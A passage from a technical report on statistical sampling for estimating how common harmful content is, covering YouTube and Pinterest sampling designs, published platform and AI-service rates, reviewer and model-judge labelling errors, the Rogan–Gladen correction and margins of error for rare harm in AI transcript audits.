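where W_h is stratum h's share of the log and a_h is its share of all the harm. In the million-transcript log, the top 1% of transcripts contained 80% of the harm. In Barnett's population, the top 1% of views contains 25% of the violations, and another 50% are spread over the next 15% of views. These rates are invented, so 1.7 is only a rough guide to what YouTube gains.

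Adding more strata would help little. Barnett split each of the four score strata in two, which lowered the standard deviation from 0.054 to 0.052 points. The variance formula gives 0.053 instead, which would raise the gain from 1.7 to 1.8. Moving the boundary of the lowest-risk stratum from 80% to 70% of views brought no improvement.

Even with stratification, one day's estimate is imprecise. Its 95% margin is about 0.11 percentage points, more than half of the rate, and a single violation in the lowest-risk stratum raises the estimate by 0.04 points. Averaging over 91 days reduces the margin to 0.011 points. This takes 364,000 labels a quarter, while a simple random sample would need about 625,000 for the same margin.

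### Adjusting the sample every day

YouTube recalculates the five sample sizes each day from the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Those earlier rates determine only how many views reviewers label that day, and the weight of each day's estimate in the quarterly average depends on views, not labels. This avoids the bias that pooled pilot labels caused in some replays.

A long window also solves the problem of small pilots. On any one day, reviewers have a 35% chance of finding no violations in the lowest-risk stratum of Barnett's population, a result that would imply the stratum needs no labels. Over 90 days they would find about 94. The 30-day window that Barnett suggested considering looks like the better choice, since it would respond sooner when rates change and reviewers would still find about 31 violations in that stratum. The allocation depends on the square root of the estimated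 rate, so it would typically be off by only 9%, which has almost no effect on the variance.

If the scores become less predictive, the daily adjustment can limit the increase in sampling error but not prevent it, although Barnett expects that it might. Suppose half of the violations in the low-, middle- and high-risk strata move to the lowest-risk stratum, perhaps because uploaders learn to evade the classifier, while the overall rate stays at 0.2%. With the old sample sizes, the standard deviation rises from 0.054 to 0.072 points, slightly worse than simple random sampling. With new optimal sample sizes, it is 0.067, a gain of 1.1. Most of the original gain is lost under any allocation because the score no longer separates violations from other videos. Restoring it requires a better classifier, and Barnett recommends that YouTube periodically check whether a new scoring rule would reduce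 the error.

### The published rate

Between the first quarter of 2020 and the first quarter of 2021, YouTube's estimates ranged from 0.17% to 0.20%, with margins of error of 0.010 to 0.015 percentage points. Barnett lists these figures correctly but in the conclusion gives the rate as "about 0.01%", which is the size of the margin of error.

Google's *Transparency Report* gives a range for every quarter. The range fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.16–0.18% two years later, and was 0.08–0.09% in the fourth quarter of 2024. The largest recent change was in the third quarter of 2021, when it fell from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%. Sampling error cannot explain a drop of that size, and Google's log of revisions to the data, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, has no entry that explains it.

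A policy change can also change the rate. YouTube adopted stricter policies on online gambling in early 2025, and Google says this raised the rate slightly. Because labels depend on the written policy, an AI service that revises its policy would also have difficulty comparing rates between quarters.

The ranges reflect only sampling error and, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, do not account for reviewers' mistakes. The metric excludes spam and live streams. In spring 2020, the pandemic left too few reviewers to finish the sample, so Google warns that some data from those weeks may not be representative. Missing labels can bias a stratified estimate if the unreviewed items differ from the reviewed ones in the same stratum.

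### Pinterest's individual draw probabilities

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses no strata. It runs the daily system introduced at the start, in which every item has its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define the sampling weight of item j, the number that controls how often the system selects it, as

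w_j = C_j^ν (s_j^γ + ε).

Here C_j is the number of views the item received that day and s_j is its score. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and ε is a small positive number that gives even an item with a score of zero some chance. (This is not the sampling weight defined earlier, which falls as the chance of selection rises.) On each draw, the chance of selecting item j is

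q_j = w_j / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N).

If y_j is 1 for a violating item and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of views that went to violating items is

Σ (C_j y_j / q_j) / Σ (C_j / q_j),

where both sums run over the sampled items. In production, Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1. The views then cancel, and each sampled item simply counts in proportion to 1/(s_j + ε). An item with a score of 0.9 counts about 1.1, while one with a score of 0.01 counts about 100.

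A day's log contains tens of millions of items, and the system selects a sample in one pass without holding them all in memory. It gives each item a random key, −log(U_j)/w_j, where U_j is a random number between 0 and 1 and w_j is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest keys. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller keys, so they are more likely to be sampled.

Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest replace a missing score with a typical value, such as the day's median. YouTube puts unscored items in a separate stratum, which is safer if they are unusually risky, because reviewers learn their violation rate and the system can sample them more often. With a median score, Pinterest would sample new uploads at the same rate as ordinary items. Its estimate would still be unbiased, but each violating upload would have a larger weight and the error would be larger.

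Leaving out unscored items would introduce bias. In Barnett's population the bias would be small, since the rate is 0.198% among scored views and 0.2% overall. It could be much larger for an AI service if the classifier fails to score particular kinds of transcripts, such as very long agent runs, and these are harmful more often than others.

### More violations in the sample

Over a year of production in three policy areas, Pinterest's samples contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating items as samples drawn in proportion to views alone. That is the right baseline because drawing items in proportion to views is equivalent to taking a simple random sample of views. But finding more violations does not by itself make the estimate more precise, as seen in the million-transcript log.

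Dobi and colleagues do not report how much narrower the production intervals became. They say 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day are enough to detect week-to-week changes of 5.0% to 6.5%. That sensitivity depends on both the prevalence and the gain from the scores. Because Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, readers cannot calculate the gain.

Their simulation compares precision using 300,000 items, of which 0.5% violate the policy. Scores average 0.8 for violating items and 0.2 for the others, and a few items receive a large share of the views. Each sample has 10,000 draws. The table gives interval widths relative to the width from sampling based on views alone, and the last column gives the inverse square of this relative width.

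| Exponent on the score, γ | Condition of the score | Violating share of the sample | Interval width | Approximate efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not used | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | as designed | 1.9% | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| 2 | as designed | about 5% | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| 4 | as designed | 20% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | moderate drift | 1.2% | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| 1 | severe drift | 0.8% | 0.88 | 1.3 |

Using the score with γ = 1 made the intervals 46% narrower. This is consistent with the earlier result that sampling in proportion to an accurate probability of harm gains nothing, because these scores are not probabilities. An item with a score of 0.8 is four times as likely to be selected as one with a score of 0.2 and the same number of views, but in this population it is tens of thousands of times as likely to violate the policy. The design therefore favors high-scoring items far less than sampling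 in proportion to the true probability would. If Pinterest replaced these scores with accurate probabilities and left γ at 1, the gain would disappear, and an exponent of about one half would be better.

A simple stratified sample would have done better here. With a cut-off at 0.5, the high-score stratum would contain about 4% of views and 97% of the violations. Splitting the labels equally between the two strata would be close to optimal and would give a gain of about 7, twice that of γ = 1. The drawback is that reviewers would expect to find only about one violation among the 5,000 low-score labels.

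### Why aggressive weighting backfired

At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items violated the policy, but extreme weights made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. With the simulation's ε of one millionth, an item with a score of 0.05 counts about 56,500 times as much in the estimate as one with a score of 0.8. The system rarely selects a low-scoring item, but one that is selected can dominate the result. Dobi and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, which fell from 43% of the labels at γ = 1 to 8% at γ = 2 and about 1% at γ = 4. They recommend the smallest exponent that finds enough violations.

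Most of this damage comes from the estimate's denominator, the total number of views, which the formula estimates from the sample even though the platform's logs record it exactly. Harmless items with very low scores make the estimated total erratic. With the score distributions used in the simulation, the variance formula implies that dividing by the true total would make the intervals at γ = 4 less than half as wide as those reported for γ = 1. Dobi and colleagues already use known totals when they estimate rates for parts of the site, such as search results. An auditor of AI transcripts also knows how many transcripts are in the log and should divide by that number.

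Known totals do not help with violating items that have low scores. The simulation contains hardly any of these items, but a real classifier misses some kinds of harm completely. With γ = 1 and the same ε, a violating item with a score of 0.001 would count about 800 times as much as one with a score of 0.8. A larger ε limits this ratio. Setting ε serves the same purpose as setting a minimum number of labels in a low-score stratum, and an auditor should do it as carefully.

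### Score drift

Classifiers become less accurate as content changes, a problem called drift. Dobi and colleagues simulated it by making the scores of violating and harmless items overlap more. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals widened. Moderate drift made them 27% wider and reduced the gain from 3.4 to 2.1. Severe drift made them 63% wider and reduced the gain to 1.3. The design was still better than ignoring the scores under severe drift, because modest differences in weight do little harm when the scores are poor.

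The effective sample size did not reveal the drift. It was 43% of the labels with no drift or moderate drift, and 49% with severe drift. It measures only how unequal the weights are, so it does not show whether the score favours the wrong items. The share of violating items in the sample did fall, from 1.9% to 0.8%, which is why Pinterest monitors both numbers. A falling share could also mean that the true rate is falling, but then the weighted estimate would fall too.

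Whenever Pinterest updates the classifier, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within their margins of error. Dobi and colleagues report that these updates have slightly changed the width of the intervals but not the estimates. An AI service could run the same check, and a persistent difference would indicate a mistake in the sampling or weighting.

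Language models now do most of Pinterest's labelling, and people check a random subset. The system processes more than a million items a day and costs about 95% less per label than human review. The lower cost allows more labels, which reduces sampling error but not labelling error. At a prevalence of 0.1%, wrongly labelling 0.1% of harmless items as harmful would almost double the measured rate. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, sampling error contributes less to day-to-day changes in the measured rate than the quality of decisions and shifts in the topics people view. More labels or better strata would not remove either of these sources of change.

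### Reusing the labels for other groups

Pinterest also uses its daily labels to compare versions of the site. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for about 250 test groups a day. The system sorts the scores into bands and estimates the prevalence within each band from the daily sample. For each test group, it then averages these estimates, weighting each band by its share of the group's views, which requires no new labels. An AI service could estimate the prevalence of harm for each model version or country in the same way.

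Unlike a stratified estimate, this one can be biased, because it assumes that items with the same score are equally likely to be in the target category in every group. Across about 300 audits, the system's 95% interval contained the estimate from fresh labels 92% of the time. It was less accurate in an experiment that filtered out items above a certain score. For two content categories, the reductions estimated from reused rates were 27% and 36%, compared with 19% and 24% from fresh labels. Xu and colleagues write that the system's estimate for every group was within the interval from fresh labels, but one estimate was 0.87%, below its interval of 0.91–1.11%.

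This probably happened because the filter acted on the score itself. It removed high-scoring items whether or not they belonged to the category, and the items that replaced them may have belonged to it more often than their scores suggested. An AI service that uses one classifier both to block outputs and to estimate how much harm remains would risk the same error. Labelling a new sample from each stratum after introducing the filter would avoid it.

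### Meta's prevalence metric

Meta also measures prevalence by views. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* explains that a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as one seen once. It does not describe strata or scores, and Wei and colleagues found the exact method unclear. Facebook released ml_sampler, software that combines model scores with random sampling, but this does not establish that the published metric uses it. An assurance statement in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) concludes that the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated, which does not show whether the sampling design was efficient.

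Meta's rates are similar to YouTube's, although Meta reports each type of violation separately. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier. Adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views over the same period.

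Some changes in these figures come from changes in how samples are labelled. On Instagram, the measured rate of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. The increase was several times the width of the published range. Meta also said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. It credits the later fall in nudity on Facebook to language models that improved enforcement, but the new measurement method could account for part of the fall.

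### Rates of sensitive conversations at OpenAI

AI services have begun to publish comparable rates but give fewer details about their methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of three kinds of distress.

| Signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
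| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

OpenAI does not say how it selected the conversations, who or what labelled them, or whether anyone reviewed conversations that its classifiers rated safe. It gives no margins of error. It describes the figures as initial estimates that could change materially, and warns that small differences in measurement can have a significant effect on such low rates. In a footnote, it discusses a system for flagging conversations, where catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives. If the published rates are the shares that this system flagged, they could be much higher or lower than the true rates.

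These are rates of sensitive conversations, not harmful outputs, since a user may describe suicidal thoughts and receive a good answer. OpenAI also reports that an update reduced the rate of responses falling short of its standards in production traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic, but it does not give the rate before or after the update.

To estimate a rate of 0.01% to within a fifth of its value, a simple random sample would need about 960,000 messages. If a classifier flagged 1% of messages and missed 20% of the relevant ones, as in the million-transcript log, optimal allocation would reduce this to about 274,000, which is still too many for most teams of human reviewers.

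The choice between measuring users and measuring messages also changes the sampling design. The rate for psychosis and mania is seven times as high per user as per message, because a user counts if any message that week shows the signs. A reviewer who labels a user may have to read all of that user's messages from the week. An auditor could reduce this work by stratifying users by the highest score among their messages. Dobi and colleagues mention a similar metric, the share of users who saw at least one violating item, and suggest sampling users first and then views, but they leave the design to future work.

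### Labelling by model on a large random sample

In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI used much larger samples and labelled them with a language model. It took about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with earlier OpenAI models, and had five newer models write a new final reply to each. A judge based on GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for 19 kinds of misconduct or safety problems. OpenAI then compared the resulting rates with production estimates, which used on the order of 200,000 or more conversations per model.

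If a model can judge every sampled conversation at an acceptable cost, stratification can be unnecessary, because a very large random sample may be simpler than a smaller stratified one. But even a random sample of 200,000 conversations is small for measuring the rarest problems. If a problem occurs in 0.01% of conversations, the sample would contain about 20 cases, and the 95% margin of error would be about 44% of the rate. This margin does not include the judge's own errors.

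The judge can also serve as the proxy in two-phase sampling. An auditor could divide the 200,000 conversations into strata by the judge's verdict or stated confidence, and have people label a sample from each stratum.

Neither OpenAI's account of sensitive conversations nor the Microsoft study described next compares its sampling with a simple random sample of the same size. The evidence that classifier scores can reduce the number of labels needed for AI transcripts therefore comes mainly from calculations, replays, and the experience of platforms that measure videos and images.

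### Targeted samples that cannot give a prevalence

Many published failure rates for AI systems come from conversations that researchers chose because they were difficult. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, report results on Production Benchmarks, a set of challenging examples based on production data. OpenAI says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A model that fails on 8% of these examples could fail on a far smaller share of all conversations. Reweighting the results cannot recover the prevalence of failures across all conversations unless each example's chance of selection is known.

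Targeted samples are useful for finding out what goes wrong. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers who are exploring a log to sample rare but important categories at a higher rate, for example mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations. It adds that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence and that a systematic statistical analysis has to follow. Researchers can still use the extra conversations to estimate prevalence if they draw them at random within each category and record the sampling rates, but not if they pick them by searching for keywords and reading whatever looks interesting.

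A Microsoft study, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), illustrates how much can be missing even when the sampling is careful. The study built detectors for eight behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or discouraging human relationships. For human validation, it used a sample deliberately chosen to include many positive cases, with 644 responses and 2,959 labels. It also applied the detectors to real conversations and had people check some of the flagged responses. In one case, it drew a stratified sample of 100 flags and weighted the results to estimate how many flags were correct.

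That procedure measures only the high-score stratum. Akpinar and colleagues state that they cannot estimate how common these behaviours are or what share of them the detectors caught, because nobody labelled a representative sample of the unflagged responses. The miss share, in the sense used for the million-transcript log, is therefore unknown.

One study of WildChat shows that little can be inferred about the prevalence of harmful outputs from a detector's flag rate. The study applied four detectors to all 10,066 responses in a random sample of English conversations.

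| Detector | Share of responses with at least one flag |
|---|---|
| Language model judge | 0.4% |
| Linear classifier, then judge | 1.5% |
| Linear classifier | 3.2% |
| Small neural network | 3.8% |

The highest rate is more than nine times the lowest, on the same responses. (The second figure is also puzzling, since the combined detector flags a behaviour only if the judge confirms it, and should therefore rarely flag more than the judge alone. The first two figures may have been switched.)

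This sample could have supported a prevalence estimate, because the conversations were selected at random. The linear classifier flagged about 320 responses. Reviewers could have labelled all of them and a random sample of the other 9,700 or so, then weighted the rate in each group by the group's size.

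## Errors by human and model reviewers

A weighted sample gives the right prevalence on average only if the labels are right. Survey theory assumes they are, but reviewers miss some harmful transcripts and label some harmless ones as harmful.

### Measured and true prevalence

Let r be the share of harmful transcripts that reviewers recognise, and let f now be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless transcripts that they label harmful. If the true prevalence is p, the estimate from their labels averages out at

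p_measured = rp + f(1 − p).

Missed harm lowers the estimate by the same proportion whether harm is common or rare, but false alarms add almost the same amount however rare harm is. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful outputs (r) and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones (f), the two errors cancel at a prevalence of about 1%. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, and at 0.01% it is 0.11%, eleven times the true value. Dobi and colleagues therefore design Pinterest's labelling prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, and they treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts have checked the items that contribute most to it.

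In the million-transcript log, suppose reviewers recognise all harm but have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With optimal allocation, the auditor would expect these results:

| Stratum | Labels | True cases | False alarms | Transcripts each label represents | Estimated harmful transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,616 | 129 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 809 |
| Unflagged | 8,384 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 118 | 1,190 |

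The estimate is about 2,000 harmful transcripts when the actual number is 1,000. Nearly all of the excess comes from about eight mistakes in the low-score stratum, each of which adds 118 transcripts to the estimate.

Changing the strata or the allocation would not remove this bias. The measured rate in stratum h averages rp_h + f(1 − p_h). Weighting these averages by stratum size always gives rp + f(1 − p), the same as for a simple random sample.

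False alarms also reduce the benefit of stratifying. With them, about 60% of the transcripts that reviewers would call harmful are in the low-score stratum, instead of 20%, so the efficiency gain falls from 3.5 to about 1.4.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An auditor who knows r and f can solve the equation for the true prevalence:

p = (p_measured − f)/(r − f).

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply it to language models that act as judges.

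However, the auditor has to know f very precisely. If the measured prevalence is 0.19%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%, the formula returns the correct prevalence, 0.1%. If the auditor instead believes that f is 0.05%, the formula returns 0.16%, and with an f of 0.15% it returns 0.04%.

Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

[Var(p_measured) + p² Var(r) + (1 − p)² Var(f)]/(r − f)².

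When p is small, uncertainty in r hardly affects the prevalence estimate, but uncertainty in f carries over almost in full. If experts check 2,000 harmless transcripts to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the standard error of f is 0.07 percentage points, which is 70% of the true prevalence. To reduce it to the sampling error of the stratified design, experts would have to check about 35,000 harmless transcripts, more than three times the size of the audit.

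Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction only when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the bias could be mistaken for a real trend. In this log, f is half the measured prevalence.

The formula gives a negative estimate if the measured prevalence is below f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points, and set negative estimates to zero. Its classifier wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, so f was 3.2% and any measured rate below that became zero. A validation set of that size would be too small to correct estimates of rare harm.

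The correction also fails when r − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. If r and f are both zero, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. Both were zero in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), which studied a food-ordering agent whose automated check passed all 100 test conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. In 125 of a set of 220 conversations, the model judge had written a note about a suspected bug, but the developers had never connected the check to those notes.

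Reusing old error rates is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' accuracy on biology questions and corrected the comparison using error rates measured on only one model's answers. The result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. For one judge, r − f was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. An auditor should therefore measure r and f again when the service changes its model.

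Even with suitable error rates, the corrected estimate may be too uncertain to use. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates in two arms of an experiment and accounted for the uncertainty in r and f, the interval for the difference between the arms included zero.

### A second review of every positive

A remedy that takes less work is to have a more careful reviewer check every transcript that the first reviewer called harmful. In the example, this would add about 141 reviews to the original 10,000, an increase of only 1.4%. The most important of these are the ones in the low-score stratum, which number about ten.

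If the second reviewer is always right, the false alarms disappear and the efficiency gain returns to 3.5. If the second reviewer upholds three in ten false alarms, perhaps because both people misread the same ambiguous transcripts, the effective false-alarm rate is 0.03% and the estimate is 30% too high, which is still much better than the 100% without a second review.

The second review cannot recover harmful transcripts that the first reviewer missed. If r is 90%, the estimate settles at 0.09%. If the second reviewer also recognises only 90% of harm and makes independent mistakes, the estimate falls to 0.081%. The second reviewer should therefore be an expert with more time rather than another member of the same team.

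To measure missed harm, the expert also has to read a random sample of the transcripts that the first reviewer called harmless. This is practical in the flagged stratum, where 500 such transcripts would contain about four missed cases. In the low-score stratum, the first reviewer would miss about 0.2 harmful transcripts among 8,384, so even a complete second review would probably find nothing. The auditor has to assume a value of r there, but a wrong value would have a limited effect on the estimate because the stratum contains only a fifth of the harm. If r were 50% there instead of 90%, the estimate would fall from 900 harmful transcripts to 820.

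Bekmetjev and colleagues show that two reviews by equally fallible people do not give a unique solution for r, f and the prevalence unless the analyst assumes a relation between the two error rates or adds a third review.

### Measuring errors within strata

So far I have assumed that the false-alarm rate f is the same in both strata. In practice, harmless transcripts with high scores often resemble harmful ones, so reviewers probably mislabel them more often. Suppose f is 5% in the flagged stratum and 0.02% in the unflagged one. The false-alarm rate is 0.07% across the whole log but 0.77% in the audit sample, because the auditor sampled flagged transcripts at a higher rate. Subtracting 0.77% from the measured prevalence of 0.17% would give a negative estimate.

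The auditor can avoid this mistake by correcting each stratum's estimate with that stratum's r and f before weighting. Dobi and colleagues instead estimate overall error rates from the random subset that people check, using the same weights as in the prevalence estimate.

The validation transcripts must be a random subsample, not a set of instructive examples. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) also describes an expert-labelled reference set, balanced between violating and harmless items, with edge cases added on purpose. That set is useful for comparing labellers, but reviewers make more mistakes on it than on ordinary content, so its error rates should not be used in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

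Reviewers should also not see the score. A reviewer who knows that the classifier flagged a transcript may be more inclined to call it harmful, and may only skim a transcript that it passed. The classifier would then appear to miss less harm than it does. For the same reason, the auditor should mix the strata in a single queue. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, hid the automated scores, the model's identity and the other reviewer's verdict from each of its two expert reviewers.

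### How well people agree about harm

A second review by experts can correct errors only if the experts agree on what counts as harmful. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose among allowing, warning, reviewing and refusing, and agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response to a user in distress was desirable.

Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) found a kappa of 0.55 on prompts that a safety classifier had misjudged, which are harder to judge than average. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians reached 0.55 on a similar measure when rating chatbot conversations about teenagers' mental health. They differed over when a safety criterion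 applied.

Clinicians' agreement on suicide risk varies widely between studies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rating 90 simulated conversations reached a reliability of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on mental health with a reliability of only 0.09 to 0.30, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Both studies gave the clinicians a rubric, so a rubric alone does not ensure agreement.

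The psychiatrists also disagreed systematically. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews they attributed their ratings to different clinical approaches. A majority vote reduces random errors but doesn't remove systematic differences. A different panel could produce a different prevalence from the same transcripts, so the written policy has to settle these differences in approach before the audit.

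Reviewers can also disagree when they are given a detailed policy. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave people and language models the same long definitions of three kinds of harm. The table shows the number of conversations per 1,000 on which three reviewers disagreed about whether the conversation contained an attempt to cause harm.

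| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The conversations came from a benchmark of harmful requests, so the rates do not apply to ordinary traffic. People often assigned a conversation to a neighbouring category, or reacted to alarming words instead of applying the written rules. On real ChatGPT conversations, the long definitions reduced disagreement between the strongest models to fewer than three conversations per 1,000. That is very consistent labelling, but at a prevalence of 0.1% the number of disagreements could still be almost three times the number of harmful transcripts.

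High agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that a prevalence estimate is right. Suppose two reviewers each flag 90% of harmful transcripts and 0.1% of harmless ones, and make mistakes independently. At a prevalence of 0.1%, they agree on 99.8% of transcripts, yet each overestimates the prevalence by 90%. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.43.

### Single reviewers and panels at Pinterest

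Dobi and colleagues compared a single review by a trained non-expert with several other ways of labelling, and scored them all against expert labels in two policy areas. The table shows how each method differs from the single review, in percentage points. A higher r and a lower f are better.

| Labeller | r, area A | f, area A | r, area B | f, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
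| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three models | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Three people had fewer false alarms and missed fewer violations than one person. The model panel had fewer false alarms than one person in area A but missed more violations, and it did about as well as one person in area B. Newer models have since replaced all three models in the panel, so the differences may now be smaller or reversed.

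The table also implies that a single person's false-alarm rate in area A was at least 2.7%, since no labeller can have a rate below zero. If that rate applied to a whole log with a prevalence of 0.1%, false alarms would outnumber true cases by 27 to one. The rate on ordinary content is probably far lower, but this comparison cannot show whether it is low enough.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. When Tian and colleagues tested GPT-5 on adult content, f was 0.5 points below a single person's with a prompt written to minimise false alarms, and 16.5 points above it with a prompt written to balance the two errors. To detect later changes, Pinterest tests its labelling model on newly added expert examples and also repeats an old test with the same model, prompt and examples. If the repeated test's result changes, the cause is a technical fault, not new kinds of content.

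### Bounding a model judge's errors

Model judges differ greatly in their error rates. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, half of which contained misbehaviour. The share of misbehaviour they missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The rates also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. The models often missed answers biased by a user's hints, but rarely raised false alarms of this kind. An auditor who measures several kinds of harm therefore needs separate error rates for each.

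Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) treat these rates as uncertain in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method uses a small set of items with both human and model labels, and a much larger set with only model labels. They use the small set to calculate a range for r and another for f, each with a 75% chance of containing the true value. They then find the values of prevalence, r and f that best explain all the labels, while keeping r and f inside their ranges. These limits introduce some bias if a range misses the true value, but they prevent a few unusual labels from producing implausible error rates.

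The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that do not use strata. A second version, which groups items by the judge's confidence and uses a separate r and f for each group, lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

When harm is rare, however, a small set of human labels leaves the ranges very wide. Suppose 1,000 human labels include one harmful transcript, which the model recognised, and one false alarm by the model. The range is then 35–94% for r, the share of harmful transcripts the model flags, and 0.06–0.36% for f, the share of harmless transcripts it flags. If the model flags 0.19% of the log, the prevalence could be anywhere from zero to almost 0.4%.

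### When a model's errors follow a pattern

A model judge can also create a false trend. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

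Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while the crowd's labels showed it falling by 0.12. Much of the false rise in Haiku's labels came from the word "you", which people use more often when they reply to each other. Replacing "you" with third-person words removed two thirds of the rise.

The Rogan–Gladen correction made the result worse, increasing the rise to 2.02 points per level. Haiku's r was about 65% and its f about 19%. The correction subtracts the same f at every level, which leaves the false trend in place, and then divides by r − f, about 0.46, which more than doubles the trend. A high kappa does not rule out this problem. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

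Haiku did not over-flag "you" in a set of chatbot dialogues, so this bias may not affect an audit of AI transcripts. A similar bias could still distort comparisons between topics, languages or model versions. Yue and Vance propose having people label a random sample, chosen with known probabilities, and using those labels to correct the model's predictions, as in score correction. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's trend. But the crowd called 7.6% of those comments toxic, and the same number of labels from a log with a prevalence of 0.1% would include far fewer positives.

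## Margins of error when few harmful transcripts are found

A design with low variance can produce a misleading margin of error even if every label is correct. The optimal design for the million-transcript log finds about 131 harmful transcripts, but fewer than two of them come from the unflagged stratum. Each transcript sampled there represents about 118 transcripts instead of 6, and the stratum accounts for 84% of the variance.

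The standard 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, is close to 95% only if the estimate is roughly normally distributed across samples and the auditor can estimate the standard error well. Neither condition holds when the estimate depends heavily on one or two transcripts.

### Audits that find no harm in the low-score stratum

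The 8,384 transcripts labeled in the unflagged stratum include 1.7 harmful ones on average, so the chance that they include none is about e^(−1.7), or 18%. An auditor who finds none estimates a prevalence of about 0.08%, all of it from the flagged stratum. The formula also gives a sampling error of zero for the unflagged stratum, because its labels are all 0. The estimated standard error of the prevalence is therefore 0.007 percentage points, while the true one is 0.017. The standard interval runs from 0.067% to 0.093% and excludes the true prevalence of 0.1%.

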